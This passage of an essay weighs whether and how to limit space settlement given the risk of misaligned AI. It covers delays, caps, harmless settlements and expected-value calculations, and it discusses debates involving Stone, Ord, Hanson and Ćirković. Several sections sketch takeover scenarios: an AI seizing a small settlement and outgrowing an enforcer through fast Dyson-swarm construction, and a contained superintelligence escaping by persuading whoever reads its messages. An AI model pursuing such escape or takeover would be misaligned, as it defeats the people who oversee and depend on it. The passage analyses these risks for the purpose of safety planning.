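### Delaying settlement

Stone preferred to wait, but in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, he called this "more of a personal preference than a strong opinion". The EA Forum version was firmer and proposed a ban. In the comments there, he said the simplest argument for not spreading through the universe was that "we have no idea what we're doing", and that this might apply to the solar system too.

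A delay meant only to address AI risk would have to cover settlement within the solar system, because a ban on interstellar travel would not protect against a dangerous AI built on Mars. But it could end much sooner than Stone's, since it would have to last only until Earth had a trustworthy AI to send with the settlers. If AI arrives as soon as now seems likely, that may happen before anyone could have founded a self-sustaining settlement even without the delay, in which case the delay would hardly hold settlement back.

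It would also be the easiest limit to enforce. Large rockets are hard to hide, few organisations can build them, and governments can refuse those organisations permission to launch. If one country defected and founded a town on Mars, the town would depend on imports for decades. That would give other countries time to negotiate, and any that supplied the town could withhold chips.

Some philosophers want a much longer pause, known as the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe and then work out what is really valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling space. Robin Hanson, who discussed Stone's post with him in 2025, had already rejected this idea in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea* (2021), which quoted proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years and called the plan "spectacularly bad". In *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, a forum discussion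 of his objection, one participant preferred an unconstrained "Age of Em", Hanson's imagined future of emulated human brains, to a reflection that never ended.

Lost time is a small part of the downside of delaying settlement. If settlements could flourish for a billion years, starting a century late would lose a ten-millionth of their total value, and starting a million years late would lose 0.1 per cent. Even the longer delay would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of a good future from 50 to 51 per cent.

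Waiting on one planet loses far more through possible extinction than through delay. At Ord's estimate of natural risk, one in ten thousand per century, a century's wait loses a thousand times as much. At the 10 per cent local risk per century in his model, people who waited ten centuries would have a 65 per cent chance of dying out first. A very long pause would also require an authority able to stop every launch. If that authority had a one in 100,000 chance per century of becoming a tyranny, the chance over a million years would be nearly 10 per cent.

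*For A Deep Reflection*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, makes a more modest case that people should wait for better decision-makers before making decisions that will matter for billions of years. AI may become such a decision-maker if it keeps improving as it has since 2023 for another decade or more. Waiting decades avoids most of the drawbacks of a million-year pause. But this plan depends on the AI being aligned, since a misaligned one would give bad advice about when to leave.

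Jelle Donders, commenting on Stone's post, agreed that it would be great to get governance right first, but was much less sure that people should wait once they can build probes that travel at more than half the speed of light. He thought some of those probes might get far enough away to escape a disaster at home. Dan Keys corrected the physics. Two probes that leave in opposite directions at 70 per cent of the speed of light move at only 94 per cent of it relative to each other, and something travelling at the speed of light could still catch them. An AI's ships would be slower than light, so a head start might help against AI, though not against vacuum decay. It would help only if the travellers did not take an unfinished AI with them.

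### Capping the number

A permanent cap on the number of settlements would keep the number of actors small. Stone did not consider staying very small a serious option, because it would leave nearly all the resources of the universe unused. But a cap would work well against the risk from misaligned AI, because fewer governments would go through an AI transition, however little energy a transition takes.

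A cap on the number of settlements would have to count governments rather than places. One government could then run a hundred towns without exceeding the cap. But if a civil war split a settlement in two, the extra government would break the cap even though no one had settled anywhere new. Preventing such splits would mean interfering in the settlement's politics, and a ban on secession could itself cause wars.

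One settlement above the cap adds little risk if it is as careful with AI as the others, but people who ignore the cap may also be careless about AI. If ten settlements each have a 1 per cent chance of a failed AI transition and failures always spread, an illegal eleventh with the same chance raises the total risk from 9.6 to 10.5 per cent. If the eleventh had a 30 per cent chance of failure, the total would be 37 per cent.

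Defectors may also multiply. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, argued that if nothing travels faster than light, a selection effect may eventually determine how colonists at the frontier behave, including how long they stay in one place and how many ships they send onwards. Settlements that respect a cap leave the empty space to those that do not. If 99 settlements obey, while one defector and its colonies double in number every century, the defector's group will number 128 after seven centuries, more than all the obedient settlements.

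The obedient settlements would therefore have to act early, while the defector's first colony was still small. Within the solar system they probably could, because a new colony would need supplies that they could cut off. If the colony were around another star, they might learn of it years after it began and need decades to reach it. A cap on the number of settlements is most practical for the first few settlements and least practical for a civilisation that already spans many stars.

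### Capping each settlement's resources

Stone also suggested letting people settle widely but capping the resources each civilisation could own. The cap would be just below the smallest amount that could start a galaxy-wide disaster, which might be one star system or a million. Only an enforcer could own more, so that it could overpower anyone who broke the rule. It could put its wealth to good use in the meantime.

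Stone saw several problems with relying on an enforcer. It would have to scatter its forces to respond quickly but concentrate them to win. Two civilisations could each stay below the limit and then combine their resources, so the enforcer would have to draw borders and watch communications, which he found hard to reconcile with free will. The enforcer might also become corrupt or start a disaster itself. Without an enforcer, civilisations could agree to join forces against anyone who exceeded the limit. But if there were billions of civilisations, a few would eventually decide that the limit was stupid and pool their resources.

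The plan also assumes, as Stone acknowledged, that a disaster takes a great deal of energy. He set aside dangers that need much less, such as self-replicating spacecraft. The ten-thousand-chip training run described earlier needs 14 megawatts, roughly the average electricity use of ten thousand Americans. The Sun gives off more than ten billion billion times as much. A limit equal to the Sun's output would not hinder AI development at all, and a limit low enough to prevent the training run would leave too little electricity for a small town. Limiting chips would be more practical, but the limit would have to fall as training became more efficient.

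Capping a settlement's resources could still make a failure less likely to spread. An AI that takes over a small settlement begins with only that settlement's industry. If the enforcer has a thousand times as much, the AI needs about ten doublings to catch up, which would take five years if its industry doubled every six months. That might be long enough for an enforcer in the same solar system to respond.

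Growth could be much faster than that. Stone, commenting on the EA Forum as JordanStone, discusses how quickly someone could build a Dyson swarm, a huge cloud of solar collectors around a star. He cites a study by Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong which assumed that collectors take five years to build, so the swarm doubles about every five years. He thinks advanced robots might cut the construction time to days or weeks. At one doubling every two weeks, the AI would catch up with the enforcer in twenty weeks, and help from another star would come far too late.

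Stone also thinks that a country far behind the leading power on Earth could overtake it by starting such a swarm. The country might build slowly and secretly with equipment it already had in space until the swarm was too large to stop. A settlement under a resource cap could try the same thing. Even an enforcer with a thousand times the energy could lose to a more intelligent opponent. Stone wrote that he "would be scared" if he controlled a Dyson swarm with human-level AI and there was a superintelligence on Earth.

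### Settlements that cannot build dangerous AI

In a comment under *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, Ord suggested making sure that almost no settlements could start a galaxy-wide disaster. He listed three kinds of settlement that might be harmless: outposts without people, societies with relatively little technology, and people living in virtual worlds.

An outpost without people would have no local government that could decide to develop a new AI. It might collect energy for a later project or produce what Ord called "pure happiness", perhaps by running computers that have pleasant experiences. Stone similarly imagined sending each star system a very capable machine that had blueprints but was not a superintelligence.

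The machines could still be dangerous. They would need capable software to mine, build and repair things light years from help. If they could also copy themselves, a software fault might cause the kind of spreading disaster the plan is meant to prevent. If every outpost used the same design, the overall chance of a fault would be roughly the same as for a single outpost, as with any copied AI. An undefended outpost would also be valuable to a hostile AI from elsewhere, which could take over its power stations unopposed.

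A low-technology society could not build advanced AI, but it would need a world with breathable air, as any low-technology refuge would, and its descendants might industrialise again. If each of a hundred such societies had a 1 per cent chance per century of doing so, the chance that at least one would in the first century would be about 63 per cent. Preventing this would require permanent supervision, and the supervisors would need the technology they denied to everyone else. Ord imagined these societies as utopias, but some of their inhabitants would surely want to know what lay beyond the limit on technology.

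In Ord's virtual worlds, people would flourish and be as inventive as they liked in surroundings maintained by machines, with no way of affecting anything outside. The machines would have to be trustworthy, and the barrier would have to hold even if somebody inside built a superintelligence. Any message to the outside might let the superintelligence escape by persuading its reader to help. Cutting off all messages would be safer, but then nobody outside could tell whether the people inside were suffering.

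Stone liked this plan because digital minds would need less energy than bodies for the same amount of good experience. He acknowledged that David Pearce and others think computers can never be conscious. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, argues that only beings capable of conscious experience can be better or worse off. If Gottlieb and Pearce are both right, a galaxy full of virtual worlds might contain nobody whose life could go well.

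Ord's last suggestion was to identify every risk of this kind in advance and put several layers of protection in place against each. This is easier for AI than for undiscovered physics, since people already know about the danger. But settlements could still build AI, so this approach depends on the rules and monitors that the other suggestions are meant to avoid.

Much of what would make a settlement harmless would also make it poor insurance. The p^n calculation applies only to settlements that can rebuild the others, which takes ships, factories and probably advanced AI. Farmers without rockets or people who cannot leave a virtual world couldn't resettle Earth after an asteroid impact. It might therefore be best to have a few fully capable settlements, close to the number that minimises the risk, and many more harmless ones.

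A defector could send a capable colony and claim it was harmless. Inspectors would have to check the ship before it left, because decades might pass before anyone visited the colony. They could look for AI chips and factory equipment, but it would be much harder to check that a machine that can build almost anything will never build an AI.

### How many settlements are worth the risk

The safest number of settlements may be too small if each one has value of its own. Suppose every settlement that survives is worth one unit, and each goes through one AI transition with a chance q of failing. If failures always spread, and we ignore local disasters, the expected value of n settlements is

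n(1 − q)^n.

Each new settlement adds a unit but reduces the chance of keeping all the others. The expected value is highest when n = −1/ln(1 − q), which is close to 1/q when q is small. The chance of survival at that point is about 1/e, or 37 per cent, whatever q is. With q at 1 per cent:

| Settlements | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 90% | 9.0 |
| 50 | 61% | 30 |
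| 100 | 37% | 37 |
| 200 | 13% | 27 |
| 500 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.04 |

In the 1 per cent example, someone who cared only about expected value would choose a hundred settlements and accept a 63 per cent chance of losing everything. Beyond about 645 settlements, the expected value would be lower than that of Earth alone. Making AI transitions safer would barely change the risk this person accepts. If q fell to one in a million, they would choose a million settlements, still with a 63 per cent chance of losing everything.

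Most people would want a better chance of survival. One reason is that later settlements may add less value than earlier ones. If total value grows as n^a, where a is between 0 and 1, expected value is highest at about a/q settlements, and the chance of survival is then e^(−a). If a is 0.5, the best number is fifty, with a 61 per cent chance of survival. If a is 0.1, it is ten, with a 90 per cent chance. Expected value therefore supports a low cap only if the first few settlements provide most of the value.

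The result also depends on being sure that the danger is real. Suppose again that alignment is equally likely to be easy everywhere, so that no transition fails, or hard everywhere, so that each has a 2 per cent chance of failing. The expected value is then

n × (½ + ½ × 0.98^n),

which never stops growing. A hundred settlements are worth about 57 units and a thousand are worth 500, even though they would almost certainly be lost if alignment were hard. Someone maximising expected value would therefore set no limit at all, because the possibility that alignment is easy outweighs everything else. This seems a better reason to distrust expected value in such a decision than to found a thousand settlements. It is also a reason to find out how hard alignment is before expanding.

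Making most settlements harmless would avoid much of this trade-off. Six settlements able to build AI and 994 harmless ones would have an expected value of 941 if a harmless settlement was worth as much as any other. If it was worth only a tenth as much, the expected value would still be 99, compared with at most 37 when every settlement could build AI. But the harmless settlements would have to be very safe. If each had a one in a thousand chance of starting a disaster, the chance that everyone survived would fall from 94 to 35 per cent.

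### When the danger never ends

The calculation changes if each settlement has a constant chance g per century of starting a disaster that spreads to all the others. Civilisation then lasts about 1/(ng) centuries on average, so n settlements provide about 1/g settlement-centuries in total, whatever n is. If every settlement-century is worth the same, this explains Ord's remark that, in the worst case, settling other star systems might add no expected value over staying in one.

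The first few settlements are still extremely valuable if they protect against local disasters. Including those disasters, the expected total is about n/(p^n + ng). In Ord's model, with p at 10 per cent and g at one in a million, this gives:

| Settlements | Expected total, in settlement-centuries |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 200 |
| 4 | 38,000 |
| 6 | 860,000 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

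In this model, going from one settlement to eight makes the future about 100,000 times as valuable, but going from eight to a thousand adds practically nothing. A cap of eight would not reduce that value, and a cap of six would reduce it by about 14 per cent. If people also valued each century of civilisation in itself, and not only the number of settlements in it, they would prefer the smaller, longer-lasting group.

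Settlement is worth more if time is limited. Suppose people have only T centuries before their worlds become uninhabitable. Without local disasters, the expected total is

(1 − e^(−ngT)) / g.

Earth may stay habitable for another billion years, or ten million centuries. If g is one in a million, a single settlement would almost certainly start a disaster within that period, and extra settlements would add no value. If g is one in a billion, a single settlement would probably reach the end of the period without starting a disaster, and a hundred settlements would be worth about 64 times as much as one. Ord's worst case therefore requires a risk high enough to end even a small civilisation before its planet becomes uninhabitable.

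If g falls as people learn, they should expand later. If it fell to a tenth of its present level within a thousand years, people could then have ten times as many settlements for a century as they could today, at the same risk. A cap that started low and rose as g fell would lose much less than a permanent one, if people could measure g well enough to know when to raise it.

### What preventing extinction would be worth

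Longtermism is the view that people should give great weight to how their actions affect the very distant future. Gottlieb thinks it reasonable to assume that the vast majority of the future's expected value, or disvalue, lies in scenarios where people settle space, because those contain the most people. On 26 June 2025, David Mathers commented that Stone's conclusion was "very bad news for longtermism if correct". If a large civilisation will destroy itself anyway, preventing extinction now gains much less than longtermists suppose.

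A hundred billion settled star systems that lasted ten million centuries would provide 10^18 settlement-centuries. If g stays at one in a million, the expected total is only a million, a trillion times smaller. A million settlement-centuries is still far more than the one we are living in, so preventing extinction would still be important even if Mathers is right. Mathers's point mainly weakens arguments that rely on the astronomical figures to outweigh everything else.

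Uncertainty weakens Mathers's point further. If there is a 1 per cent chance that no such danger exists and the full 10^18 is possible, the expected total is about 10^16, which is a hundred times less than the optimistic figure, not a trillion times less. Dan Keys thought the expected value of our future would be greatly reduced if almost every large civilisation destroyed itself, but he rejected that claim. He leaned towards a weaker reading, that more than half do, and thought this would hardly change the overall picture.

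If the future is worth 1/g, cutting g by 1 per cent increases its value as much as raising this century's chance of survival from 99 to 100 per cent. Longtermists who accept Stone's argument should therefore spend more of their effort on making later civilisations safe, if they can find useful ways to do so now. Stone thought the best thing to work on at present was AI alignment, which would make both this century and later civilisations safer.

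Limits are less harmful on other moral views. Gottlieb describes people who believe that an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and who therefore see no loss in failing to create happy people. On that view, a cap that leaves most of the galaxy empty does little direct harm. If life in space would contain more suffering than happiness, a cap would be beneficial even if AI posed no risk.

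### The dispute over restraint

Deudney argued against settling space in his book *Dark Skies* (2020). Lit Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space* introduces an interview in which he calls "space expansionism" a dangerous and utopian project that masks important risks to civilisation. Kenneth Roy, a space enthusiast and engineer who works on ways of making other worlds habitable, reviewed the book and urged everyone involved in space studies to understand the counterarguments.

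Phil Torres (now Émile P. Torres), who wrote the Nautilus essay, made a related argument in 2018. Settlers on different worlds would diverge through natural selection and, much faster, by redesigning their bodies and minds. Eventually they might not understand one another or even believe that the others were conscious. Each side would arm itself against attack and see the other's defences as a threat. A common government could calm such fears among neighbours, but not among people separated by decades of travel. Deterrence would fail too, because a victim with billions of possible enemies could not tell which one had struck.

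The astronomer Milan Ćirković replied in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*. He thought Torres had projected human aggression, a product of natural selection, onto beings who would have left it behind once natural selection no longer shaped them. He expected defenders between stars to have an overwhelming advantage, and saw no reason to plunder a defended system when billions of others were free. He also doubted that anyone could build a weapon able to destroy a galaxy. Pulling apart the stars of the Milky Way would take about 6 × 10^50 joules, more than would be released by converting the entire mass of 3,000 stars like the Sun into energy.

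These replies are good answers to the worry about wars between posthuman species, but weaker answers to the worry about AI. A misaligned AI could expand because its goals require resources, even if it inherited no aggression. Ćirković says that an AI that wanted to make as many spaceships as possible would easily defeat one that wanted to make paperclips, and would be more likely to fill the universe with its values. He offers this as a reason not to expect every strange goal to be equally common, but it also suggests that the successful misaligned AIs would be the expansionist ones.

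He is confident in defence except when there is a "huge technological imbalance", which he considers highly unlikely between two human factions. An AI transition could create that imbalance within months. An AI would also only need to defeat the settlements, not tear the galaxy apart.

Distance between settlements strengthens the argument from cultural divergence but weakens the one from misaligned AI. Ćirković points out that messages within the solar system take only minutes or hours, and that the years-long delays between nearby stars resemble those in ancient empires. He concludes that Torres's fears apply mainly to a distant galactic future and hardly at all to a colony on Mars. He is right about cultural divergence, but the danger from AI is greatest among close neighbours, which have little warning and few places to hide.

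Ćirković also mentions the "asteroid test", under which a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest natural risk that people cannot yet avoid. He gives the traditional figure for the risk of an asteroid ending humanity, which is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. He uses the test to dismiss worries about vacuum decay. Ten settlements whose AI transitions each had a 1 per cent chance of ending in a spreading disaster would fail the test by a factor of almost 100,000.

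He is more persuasive about the problems that restraint would not solve. If humanity stays at home, another intelligent species may fill the galaxy with its own values, and a peaceful Earth would be an easy target for a hostile species. Stone agreed in 2026 that aliens would strengthen the case for expanding quickly, because limiting human settlements would not limit the number of powerful actors. Hanson's selection effect creates the same difficulty among humans. Torres has good reason to fear a frontier that nobody can govern, but if restraint were voluntary, those least willing to hold back would settle it.

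Finally, Ćirković argues that preventing conflict by preventing diversity would require repression on Earth as well as in space, because people on Earth will also change their bodies, minds and beliefs, and can attack one another more easily than they could across the galaxy. He found such repression repugnant. A limit on AI would also have to apply on Earth, where several governments may already be able to support advanced AI projects. But it would restrict only how people build AI, and settlers could still change their customs and even their bodies as much as they liked.
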